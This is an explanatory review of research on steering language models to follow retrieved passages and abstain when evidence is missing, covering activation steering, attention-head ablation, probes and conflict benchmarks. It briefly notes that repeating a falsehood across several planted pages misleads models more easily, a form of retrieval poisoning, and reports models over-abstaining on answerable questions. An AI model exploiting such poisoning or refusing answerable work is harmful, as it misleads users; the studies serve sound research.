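# Steering language models to rely on supplied documents: following passages that contradict memory and declining when evidence is missing

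## What does it mean for a model to rely on documents, and what is steering?

A large language model can draw an answer from facts stored in its weights or from facts in its prompt. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and researchers call the facts stored in them parametric memory. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. People also paste in documents themselves. In both cases, the person asking usually wants the answer to come from the supplied text.

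When the passage contradicts a model's memory, which is called a knowledge conflict, the model sometimes answers from memory. When the passage lacks the answer, the model sometimes answers anyway. To change this behavior, developers can write firmer instructions, change the rule by which the model picks its next word, or retrain it. They can also use activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing its weights. This requires access to the internal state, so most experiments use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The models tested mostly have between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and most of the tests are short question-answering tasks.

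### Four kinds of passage

Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight model, to name the head of Starbucks (*ContextFocus*, 2026). The prompt included a one-sentence passage naming Brian Niccol as chief executive, but the model replied that Kevin Johnson held the job and that Niccol ran the restaurant chain Chipotle. The passage was right, because Niccol had left Chipotle for Starbucks in 2024. He was still in the post in October 2026, according to Observer's *Brian Niccol Says Starbucks Is Back. Pumpkin Spice Season Will Tell* (2026). A model could now make the same mistake about Apple, where John Ternus replaced Tim Cook on 1 September, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026).

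So the answer in this model's memory is "Kevin Johnson", which is out of date. The passage supplied with the question could relate to that answer in four ways.

| Passage | Chief executive it names | Response of a document-reliant model | True in 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An old news report, which agrees with memory | Kevin Johnson | Kevin Johnson | No |
| A current report, which contradicts memory | Brian Niccol | Brian Niccol | Yes |
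| A report on store closures, which lacks the answer | None | The passage does not give the name | Yes, but it leaves the question open |
| A doctored page, which is false | Mary Quant, the fashion designer | Mary Quant | No |

When a document agrees with a model's memory, the model gives the same answer whether it reads the document or ignores it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) raises this problem with tests that score only whether the answer is right. Researchers therefore create conflicts between the document and the model's memory, so that the answer shows which source the model used.

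Observer's article on the store closures quotes Mike Grams, the chief operating officer of Starbucks. Given only the paragraph that quotes him and asked to name the chief executive, a model might answer "Mike Grams", the nearest executive in the text. A newer model might answer "Brian Niccol" from memory, which is correct but not supported by the passage. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, count both answers as errors and call the second internal knowledge leakage. Under their strict standard, a model should answer only when the passage is sufficient and otherwise abstain (decline to answer). That suits a lawyer who has to trace every answer to a page, but someone who just wants the name would probably prefer the correct answer from memory.

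The doctored page shows the difference between context faithfulness and truthfulness. An answer is faithful if it matches the passage, whether or not the passage is true, and truthful if it matches the world. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) similarly distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict, ignore or add to the supplied text. Given the doctored page, the answer "Mary Quant" is faithful but factually wrong. Given the report on closures, "Brian Niccol" is factually correct but unfaithful. Given the current report, "Kevin Johnson" is both unfaithful and factually wrong.

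The current report and the doctored page pose much the same problem for the model because both contradict its memory. Mary Quant might stand out as implausible, but plausibility would be little help against a forged page naming a different coffee executive. Any general push toward the passage should therefore make the model follow both corrections and falsehoods, and whether that is desirable depends on who controls the documents. A model could also answer from the passage and mention the contradiction. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a 2025 study of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, describes a partial example in which the model's written reasoning acknowledged that a false passage contradicted what it had learned, then deferred to the passage.

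### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, for most of its experiments. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector.

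A layer does two things. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. For the vector x at position i:

x_mid = x + attention(vectors at positions 1 to i)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running total is called the residual stream. An activation, written h here, is its value at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

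Researchers are especially interested in the last position of the prompt because, by then, the attention heads can have gathered information from the whole passage and question, and the layers can have added information stored in the weights. Anand and colleagues take their activations there for this reason.

### The steering recipe

Steering starts with two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest. For a vector that favours the passage, set A might contain questions with passages and set B the same questions alone. The researcher runs the model on every prompt, records h at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other:

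v = mean(h on set A) − mean(h on set B)

This is a difference in means, and v is the steering vector. Later, when the model answers a new question, the researcher adds v to the activation at that layer:

h′ = h + m·v

The number m is the steering strength. At m = 0 nothing changes, and a negative m pushes toward set B. Anand and colleagues add the vector at every position after the end of the prompt, so it affects each token of the model's answer. The layers above then process h′ as they would any other activation.

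Real vectors have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two prompts in set A give the activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with mean (3, 1, 1). Two prompts in set B give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), with mean (1, 2, 1). Then

v = (3, 1, 1) − (1, 2, 1) = (2, −1, 0)

The third entry varied from prompt to prompt, but by the same average amount in both sets, so it cancelled. Now take a new activation h = (1, 2, 3) and set m = 2:

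h′ = (1, 2, 3) + 2·(2, −1, 0) = (5, 0, 3)

If the first entry determined the score for "Niccol" and the second the score for "Johnson", the unsteered model would answer "Johnson", by 2 to 1, and the steered model would answer "Niccol", by 5 to 0. On the actual Starbucks question, Llama-3.1-8B switched to "Brian Niccol" at steering strengths of 1 and 2, but at 3 it stopped after writing "Brian Nic".

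Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the vectors are scaled differently. Anand and colleagues multiply the raw difference by 2, while Itai and colleagues scale their vector to length 1 and multiply it by 16. In the toy example, v has length √5, about 2.24, so a strength of 2 on the raw vector equals a strength of about 4.5 on the vector scaled to length 1. Researchers choose the layer mostly by trial and error, keeping the one that works best on questions they have set aside. It is usually a middle layer.

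The recipe's weak point is that v picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. For example, prompts with passages are longer, so v can partly encode length as well as reliance on the passage. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) calls such vectors entangled, meaning that several concepts share one direction.

The idea builds on earlier work. By 2013, arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies, and by 2016 researchers were making faces in generated images smile by shifting activations along a "smile" direction. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found vectors that steer a language model's output, but each vector had to be found by gradient descent. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which avoids this search by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another,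 such as "Hate" from "Love". With that vector added, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so that the vector would reflect little except the choice of answer. They also found that large multipliers degraded the text. Li and colleagues had developed a related method that shifts individual attention heads toward truthful answers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still averages over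 many pairs, using a difference of means for its own vectors.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation. The researcher collects activations with known labels, such as "the passage answers the question" and "it does not", and fits a set of weights, one per entry. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, trained a probe on those two labels and compared it with a difference-in-means direction for unanswerability. A steering vector can also serve as the weights. With v = (2, −1, 0), the toy activation scores 0 before steering and 10 after it. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Steering can test whether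 it does, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. If pushing activations along the probe's direction consistently changes the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction plays a causal part.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the language model's activations. It represents each activation as a long list of units called latents, nearly all of them at zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few that are active. Each latent has a fixed direction, so an SAE might represent (5, 0, 3) as five parts of a latent pointing along (1, 0, 0) and three parts of one pointing along (0, 0, 1). Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active latents. This doesn't guarantee that each latent will correspond to one recognisable thing, but researchers hope it will, so that they can steer with a single latent's direction and avoid the mixture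 in a difference in means.

### How the tests work

The main conflict tests take a true passage and swap the answer for a false one. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method behind the test set now known as NQ-Swap. The method starts from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with passages from Wikipedia. Software picks out the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage. In the standard version, the replacement is another answer of the same type from the same collection. For example, in one altered passage on the First World War, the United States declares war on Taiwan, so a faithful model should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the US fought. NQ-Swap has about 4,000 questions, according to *AdaCAD* (2024).

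Human graders checked 80 to 100 examples per condition and found 84% of these same-type swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. When the graders marked the answer in the passage themselves, they matched the intended one 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the originals, so even a model that always followed the passage would probably fall short of a full score.

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConFiQA, which has three parts of 6,000 questions each. The researchers drew facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database, so that models would be likely to have them in memory. GPT-4 wrote a true description around each fact, and the researchers then replaced the true answer with a false one. Each question in the QA part needs one fact. Questions in the MR part need a chain of two to four facts, one of which is false, and in the MC part every fact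 in the chain is false. One MC passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. Asked for the head of state of Moore's country, a model that follows the passage answers Komšić, and a model that relies on memory answers Charles III. A model can also get a chained question wrong because it fails to reason through the chain.

Scoring a conflict test means sorting responses into three groups. The passage-answer rate, p_s, is the share that give the swapped-in answer, and the memory-answer rate, p_o, is the share that give the original. The rest give some other answer or none. Longpre and colleagues also defined a memorization ratio, or memory ratio:

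M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Say a model faces 200 conflict questions and gives the passage's answer 110 times, the original answer 50 times and something else 40 times. Then p_s is 55%, p_o is 25%, and the memory ratio is 50/(50 + 110), or about 31%.

The ratio leaves out the 40 other responses, so it can make a damaged model look better than it is. When Anand and colleagues raised their steering strength from 2 to 3, p_s fell from 70.8% to 57.3%, yet the memory ratio improved slightly, from 9.6% to 9.3%. p_s is the safer measure, but in ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues exclude from it responses that negate the passage's answer or also contain the original one. "The passage gives Komšić, but it is really Charles III" therefore counts toward p_o, and so does a response that follows the passage and merely notes the discrepancy.

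Passages that lack the answer need a different kind of test. For SQuAD 2.0, an extension of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty that the paragraph mentions but doesn't name. The plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the paragraph names shortly afterwards. For both people and machines, roughly half of all wrong answers to such questions exactly matched the plausible one. The labels are good but imperfect, since 7 of 100 questions that the researchers inspected were in fact answerable.

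Itai and colleagues give formulas for two rates that summarise behaviour on a test like this. The abstention rate is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. If a model declines 70 of 100 questions whose passages lack the answer, and 15 of 100 whose passages contain it, its abstention rate is 70% and its over-abstention rate is 15%. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, it also over-answered 30 times, and if 12 of those answers were true, leakage would be 12%.

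Neither rate means much alone, because a model that declined every question would score 100% on both. On SQuAD 2.0, where about half the test questions are unanswerable, declining every question scored 48.9 out of 100 in 2018, when the best system scored 66.3. Zhang and colleagues make this strategy harder to exploit by asking each question twice, once with a passage that answers it and once with the key information in that passage altered. A model does well only if it answers the first time and declines the second.

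## How often do unsteered models ignore the passage or answer without evidence?

Leading commercial models now follow a single contradicting passage almost every time, at least on short factual questions. They do worse when the evidence is missing. The measured rate of answering without evidence depends heavily on whether the model can search, the type of question and what the researchers count as declining.

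### Keeping the remembered answer

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, mostly about films and other creative works. Each prompt opened with one false sentence, for example that John Farrow directed the television series *Breaking Bad*, and then asked the question. In a second version, the model first answered from memory, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model gave the false sentence's answer. "Well-known facts" are the one-third of questions whose subjects have the most-viewed Wikipedia pages.

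| Model | False sentence alone | After answering from memory | After answering from memory, well-known facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% |

The first column is the closest to ordinary RAG, where the model sees a document before it has given an answer. This test was fairly easy because on many questions the model had no correct answer to give up. Without a passage, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 only 40%.

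Older results look much worse. According to Jeripity Venkata, the models that Longpre and colleagues tested in 2021 kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Those passages were made by swapping a name, so the rest of the text still described the original person or place, which made the false answer less plausible. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Jian Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and its models followed them about 96% of the time. So some of the apparent progress since 2021 comes from more convincing passages, and the studies differ in too many ways to show how much comes from the models.

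Both kinds of test rely on invented falsehoods, whereas Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, built a benchmark called CoFaithfulQA from real passages that contradict a model's mistaken memory. They asked the model each question several times without a passage and kept the questions on which it gave the same answer at least half the time. Two other models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, then compared that answer with the passage, and a question counted as a conflict only if both found that the two disagreed. When given the passages, Llama-3-8B still repeated its wrong answer on 7% to 14% of questions and gave the passage's answer on 53% to 78%, depending on which of six datasets the questions came from.

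On ConFiQA's invented passages, the same model gave the remembered answer to 39% of the single-fact questions and the passage's answer to only 26%. A developer who tests only on invented passages could therefore greatly overestimate how often the model will ignore real documents. The comparison is imperfect because ConFiQA's facts were chosen to be well known. On ConFiQA's hardest part, Llama-3-8B had a memory ratio of 75%, but 82% of its responses gave neither answer.

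### What moves the rate

The last column of the table shows the effect of a firmly held answer. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 had committed to an answer, it changed its answer on 95% of obscure facts and 72% of well-known ones. Llama 4 Maverick kept correct answers more often than wrong ones. When the prompt restated its earlier answer, it changed its answer on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

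How often a fact changes may matter more than how well known it is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that changeability was the strongest and most consistent sign that a model would not follow a passage. If so, models are least likely to follow documents on facts like the name of a chief executive, where up-to-date documents are most useful. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. This is weak evidence against the effect, because PopQA's facts hardly ever change and edits to an entry may have nothing to do with the fact in question.

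Models seem to reject implausible claims more often. Of the 60 false sentences that Llama 4 Maverick rejected when given them alone, a minority were impossible because of their dates. One linked John Farrow to *Breaking Bad*, which began decades after he died, and another made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul. But most of the 60 concerned facts already in the model's memory, so prior knowledge probably explains more of the rejections than implausibility does.

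Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open-weight models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Averaged over six kinds of fact, the models gave the remembered answer 24% of the time. Larger models did so more often, partly because the smallest ones had no answer stored. Replacing the bare claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models give the passage's answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

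Repeating a false claim also makes models more likely to follow it. When the claim appeared twice, every model in the Pythia family, an older set of research models, followed it 85% to 97% of the time, and further copies added little. According to Jeripity Venkata, Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that models given 50 to 100 retrieved passages fell back on memory less than 3.6% of the time. Planting the same falsehood on several pages may therefore mislead a model more easily than planting it on one.

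The question's wording affected the results most. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the question-and-answer format above, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Fouilhé and colleagues had the models continue raw text instead of replying to a chat message, so chatbots may be less sensitive to wording. Still, a result from a single question format is weak evidence of a model's general tendency.

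### Replies that give both answers

Suppose a model reads the doctored Starbucks page and replies, "The page names Mary Quant, but the chief executive is Brian Niccol." ConFiQA's rule counts this as a memory answer, but most people who had pasted in the page without checking it would prefer this reply to just "Mary Quant".

Scores can change a lot depending on how replies that give both answers are counted. Suppose 60 of 100 replies give only the passage's answer, 25 give only the remembered one and 15 give both. Under ConFiQA's rule, p_s is 60% and the memory ratio is 40%. If the 15 count as faithful because they report the passage correctly, p_s is 75% and the ratio is 25%. Replies that commit to neither answer create a similar problem in real data. DeepSeek V3 gave such replies 25.5% of the time after it had answered from memory, so its rate of accepting the new source could be anywhere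 from 53% to 79%, depending on how they are counted.

However, not every such reply should count as a success. Given the current report, a model with outdated memory could write, "The report names Brian Niccol, but it is really Kevin Johnson," which wrongly corrects an accurate report. A reader would still learn that the sources disagree, but a program that extracts only the final answer would lose that information. It would be better to score separately whether the reply reports the passage accurately and which answer it endorses. Jeripity Venkata's scoring, like most, has no category for a reply that contains both answers.

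### Answering when the evidence is missing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of abstention, combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline. One dataset was SQuAD 2.0, but most dealt with other problems, such as false premises and questions that nobody can answer. The 20 models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranged from near-perfect abstention on one dataset to almost none on another. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones.

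*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models in a setting closer to RAG. It uses a copy of a Minecraft wiki frozen on 31 March 2025 and 300 questions about things added to the video game later. One question is how much protection copper horse armor gives. The frozen wiki covers leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, so a search returns relevant pages that don't contain the answer. On average, the 27 models tested, 20 of them open-weight, correctly abstained 17.1% of the time without documents and 56.4% of the time after one search that returned five passages. Size and release date made no significant difference.

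A model could fail by inventing a number or by denying that the item exists. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points, when it gives 4. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures because something can exist without being mentioned on the page. When they repeated the analysis with denials counted as abstentions, retrieval still helped, but their results on release date changed.

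*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a simpler test, with 400 questions from each of three datasets and the supporting passages removed from the collection. A baseline search system refused 76.7% of the time, answered wrongly 12.8% of the time, and still answered correctly the remaining 10% or so. Zhang and colleagues would call much of those correct answers internal knowledge leakage.

The newest models can abstain reliably when the task offers abstention as an explicit choice. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence". On 36 runs where that was the correct response, GPT-6 Astra gave it every time, Claude Opus 5.5 gave it 35 times, and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 5 times. But on the runs that tested recognition, GPT-6 Astra also gave it 38.8% of the time, mostly without looking at an image, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave it 4.2% of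 the time.

A generally cautious model can appear to have good judgement in a test like this, because it abstains often whether or not the answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) checks for this by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice science questions with a wrong one. If models abstained because they noticed that the answer was missing, the abstention rate should have risen sharply. It rose by only 5 points on average across eight models. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions even when the correct option was present. Neither test supplies text passages, so they only hint at how these models would treat an incomplete document.

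### Longer reasoning and search

Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two models trained to reason at length than in the ordinary models they were built from. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite. A year later, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reported that models in the GPT-5.4 family also abstained less on instructions to robots when reasoning effort was higher.

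In *DeclineCraft*, switching reasoning on lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models when they had no documents, mostly because they denied that the item existed instead of saying "I don't know." With documents from one search in the prompt, reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

Search brings a different problem. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, paired answerable questions with similar unanswerable ones, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" They call it over-searching when a model goes on searching after it has stopped being useful. To measure the waste, they divide total cost by the number of correct responses, counting a proper abstention as correct:

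cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

Giving nine models a search tool raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average. The average cost per correct response doubled, from 382 to 765.

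The search results mattered far more. Six of the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, but 16% to 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support one. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the searches found indicated that a question had no answer, since people rarely write pages about questions nobody can answer.

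*DeclineCraft* seems to contradict this, because there a search more than tripled abstention. The difference is probably due to the type of question. A model can tell that tigers don't lay eggs without reading anything, so documents can only distract it, but it has to see the wiki's list of other armors to tell that copper horse armor is missing. Both studies found that searching repeatedly can make models worse at abstaining. When Thakur and colleagues allowed up to two more rounds, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about the Sulfur Cube, then searched further and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

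Models can correctly abstain less often without giving more wrong answers. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that need several steps, one of which is impossible. Search lowered the rate of correct refusals in nine of the ten models, but wrong answers rose in only two. Claude Sonnet 5's correct refusals fell from 39.6% to 26.8%, while its wrong answers stayed at about 47%. The share of runs in which it used up its eight searches and returned nothing grew to 23.3%. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches, but it answered wrongly 72.7% of the time. Developers could turn the empty runs into abstentions by having the software report that the search found no answer, but it would also report this whenever a model ran out of searches on an answerable question.

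## What inside a model decides between the passage and memory?

The remembered answer and the passage's answer compete at the last position of the prompt, where the model picks the first word of its reply. Researchers look for the parts that carry each answer by switching a part off, or replacing its output with one recorded on another prompt, and checking whether the reply changes. They have found such parts among the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and single directions in the residual stream. The findings overlap, but there is no agreed account yet.

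### Attention heads that recall and heads that copy

Jin, Cao and colleagues did the early work on attention heads in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). They gave older models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:", and used only questions the model could answer correctly from memory. In GPT-2 XL, they blocked the last position in the prompt from attending to chosen words. Information about the question reached the last position in the early and middle layers, and information about the competing answers reached it in later layers. When the model was about to answer "Paris", hiding "Rome" from the last position made that answer more likely. Hiding "France" in the false sentence made it less likely, which suggests the model used that word to recall the capital.

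The late heads seemed to fall into two groups: memory heads, which bring in the remembered answer, and context heads, which copy the answer from the prompt. Jin and colleagues scored each head by path patching. They recorded every head's output on the original prompt and on a copy with "Rome" replaced by an unknown-word marker. Then they reran the original prompt, replacing one head's output with its output from the altered copy and holding all the other heads at their original outputs. The head's score was the resulting change in the gap between the two answers' probabilities.

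Their method, PH3, sets the outputs of the top-scoring heads in one group to zero. Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average memory-answer rate from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average passage-answer rate from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked on questions about official languages and continents. However, on real Google queries with five retrieved passages each, PH3 improved recall of the correct answer by only 6.2 points on average. Jin and colleagues did not measure how removing the heads affected the models' other abilities.

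The division of heads into those that favour memory and those that favour the passage did not hold when the false claim became more convincing. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They picked out the four whose removal most favoured the passage's answer when the conflict was a single false sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the falsehood, removing two of those four made the passage's answer less likely. Removing one of them raised the probability of that answer by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. The same head can therefore favour memory on one prompt and the passage on another, depending on what it receives from earlier layers.

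The effects of removing attention heads can also cancel out. Li and colleagues tried to restore a model's remembered answer when a coherent paragraph contradicted it. The answer's probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and to 0.24 with three, but fell back to 0.14 with ten. They explain this with a toy two-layer model, in which an early head locates the text to copy and a later head copies it. If only the early head is removed, the later one recalls the stored fact instead. Removing both, as PH3 would, loses the remembered answer.

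The JuICE method (short for "Just Run Twice") runs the model twice on each prompt. The first run records the outputs of about five chosen attention heads. The second run adds scaled copies of those outputs, with a positive scale to strengthen a head and a negative one to weaken it. The correction therefore reflects what the heads did before other edits changed their inputs. JuICE uses only heads that did no harm on any of the conflict types tried during selection.

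It works well for getting a model to answer from memory. When given coherent false paragraphs, Gemma-2b gave the true answer 0.2% of the time unedited, 42.4% with PH3 and 73.4% with JuICE. Pushing a model toward the passage brought smaller gains on NQ-Swap. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer on that dataset.

| Model | Unedited | Written instruction | PH3 | JuICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
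| Gemma-2b | 38.7% | 40.9% | 51.0% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 24.5% | 39.6% | 48.2% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.5% | 33.4% | 25.3% | 35.3% |

On LLaMA3-8B, JuICE beat a plain instruction by only 2 points. Its average lead over five test sets was 20 points, but about half of that came from one task on proverb endings. The models were also base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the plain instruction was probably a weak baseline.

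### Feed-forward layers

Researchers generally think that the feed-forward layers store most of a model's facts. Such a layer adds up thousands of stored vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Huang and colleagues counted how many of these coefficients were above zero in each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a band of middle-to-late layers, the count was higher for answers that contradicted the passage than for answers that agreed with it. Their method, ParamMute, sets the feed-forward output to zero in the eight layers with the largest difference and leaves the attention heads in those layers unmodified.

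Averaged over the six datasets in CoFaithfulQA, muting alone raised the passage-answer rate from 63.4% to 68.6% and lowered the memory-answer rate from 10.9% to 6.3%. The full method also trains the model to prefer the passage. Training alone gave a passage-answer rate of 69.5% and a memory-answer rate of 7.0%. Adding muting to the training lowered the memory-answer rate to 6.2% but left the passage-answer rate at 69.5%.

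The choice of layers mattered less than the method's rationale suggests. With the same training, muting eight randomly chosen feed-forward layers still gave a passage-answer rate of 67.7%, and muting attention instead of the feed-forward part gave 68.4%. Muting the bottom layers lowered the rate to 62.3%. The rate also dropped sharply when Huang and colleagues muted ten of their chosen layers instead of eight, so these layers must do more than store facts. Jin and colleagues had found that zeroing late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL made little or no difference, so the role of these layers may vary from model to model.

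### Signs of a conflict before the answer appears

Researchers can also study the choice without changing the model. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), Zhao, Du and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3-8B to distinguish passages that contradicted its memory from passages that supported it. The probes read the activation at the last position, before the model generated any text. They did no better than chance in the earliest layers, improved from about layer 8 and peaked at about 90% accuracy around layers 13 and 14. Another set of probes, which predicted which answer the model would give, kept improving until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source.

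A RAG system could use such a probe to warn the user of a conflict without changing the answer. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) instead uses the finding to build a steering method, SpARE. The 90% figure comes from NQ-Swap, whose altered passages read less fluently than the originals, so the probes may have partly detected clumsy text.

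The answers themselves become readable at later layers. Fouilhé and colleagues scored the remembered capital and the false one at every layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers. In all the model families they tested, the two scores separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

What happens to the correct answer when a false claim wins is harder to establish. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, tested two explanations. Just before the output step, a model rescales its vector x to a standard length, so the score of an answer y is

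score(y) = (x / ‖x‖) · w_y

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and w_y is a fixed vector for that answer. Shrinking x as a whole therefore changes nothing. A false claim could still lower the correct answer's score by adding so much other content that the correct part becomes a small share of a much longer vector, which Zhang and Lin call dilution. Or it could rotate the vector. For example, (4, 3) and (3, 4) are both 5 long, but (4, 3) favours the answer on the first axis and (3, 4) the answer on the second.

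Zhang and Lin gave Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B 300 multiple-choice questions, with added text that presented a wrong option as fact. They analysed the cases where a model switched away from a correct answer. The length of the model's internal vector hardly changed, with a ratio of old length to new of 0.978 in Llama, about 1.01 in Qwen and 1.06 in GLM. Only a ratio well below 1 would indicate much dilution. The vector's change was nearly perpendicular to the correct answer's vector, with average cosines between −0.06 and −0.15, where −1 would mean direct cancellation. Zhang and Lin conclude that the model bypasses the remembered answer without erasing it, and so only simulates adopting the new claim.

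The lengths are good evidence against dilution, since even Llama's vector grew by only about 2%. The case for an intact memory is weaker. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of numbers each are almost always nearly at right angles, so a small cosine is weak evidence of what happened to the memory. Zhang and Lin also report that the cosine accounts for 87% to 90% of the variation in the score drop in GLM and Qwen. But their formula makes the drop roughly proportional to the cosine, so a close match was expected. Showing that the remembered answer is still available would require an intervention that brings it back.

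### One direction that sets the source

Minder, Du and colleagues came closest to such an intervention in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). Each of their prompts contained a false statement, a question and an instruction to ignore the context or rely only on it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task until it reliably followed either instruction. Then they ran it on two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the attention outputs at the last position from one run into the other.

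Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer in either direction, but the passage's answer became readable only after layer 24. Minder and colleagues therefore think that the earlier layers determine which source the model uses and later layers retrieve the answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that probes best predicted which source the model would use at layer 16.

Next they looked for a single direction at layer 16 that held this setting. They used gradient descent to adjust a vector u, of length 1, until exchanging the part of the activation that lay along u flipped the answer. To control the model, they then removed the instruction from the prompt and edited the activation:

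h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

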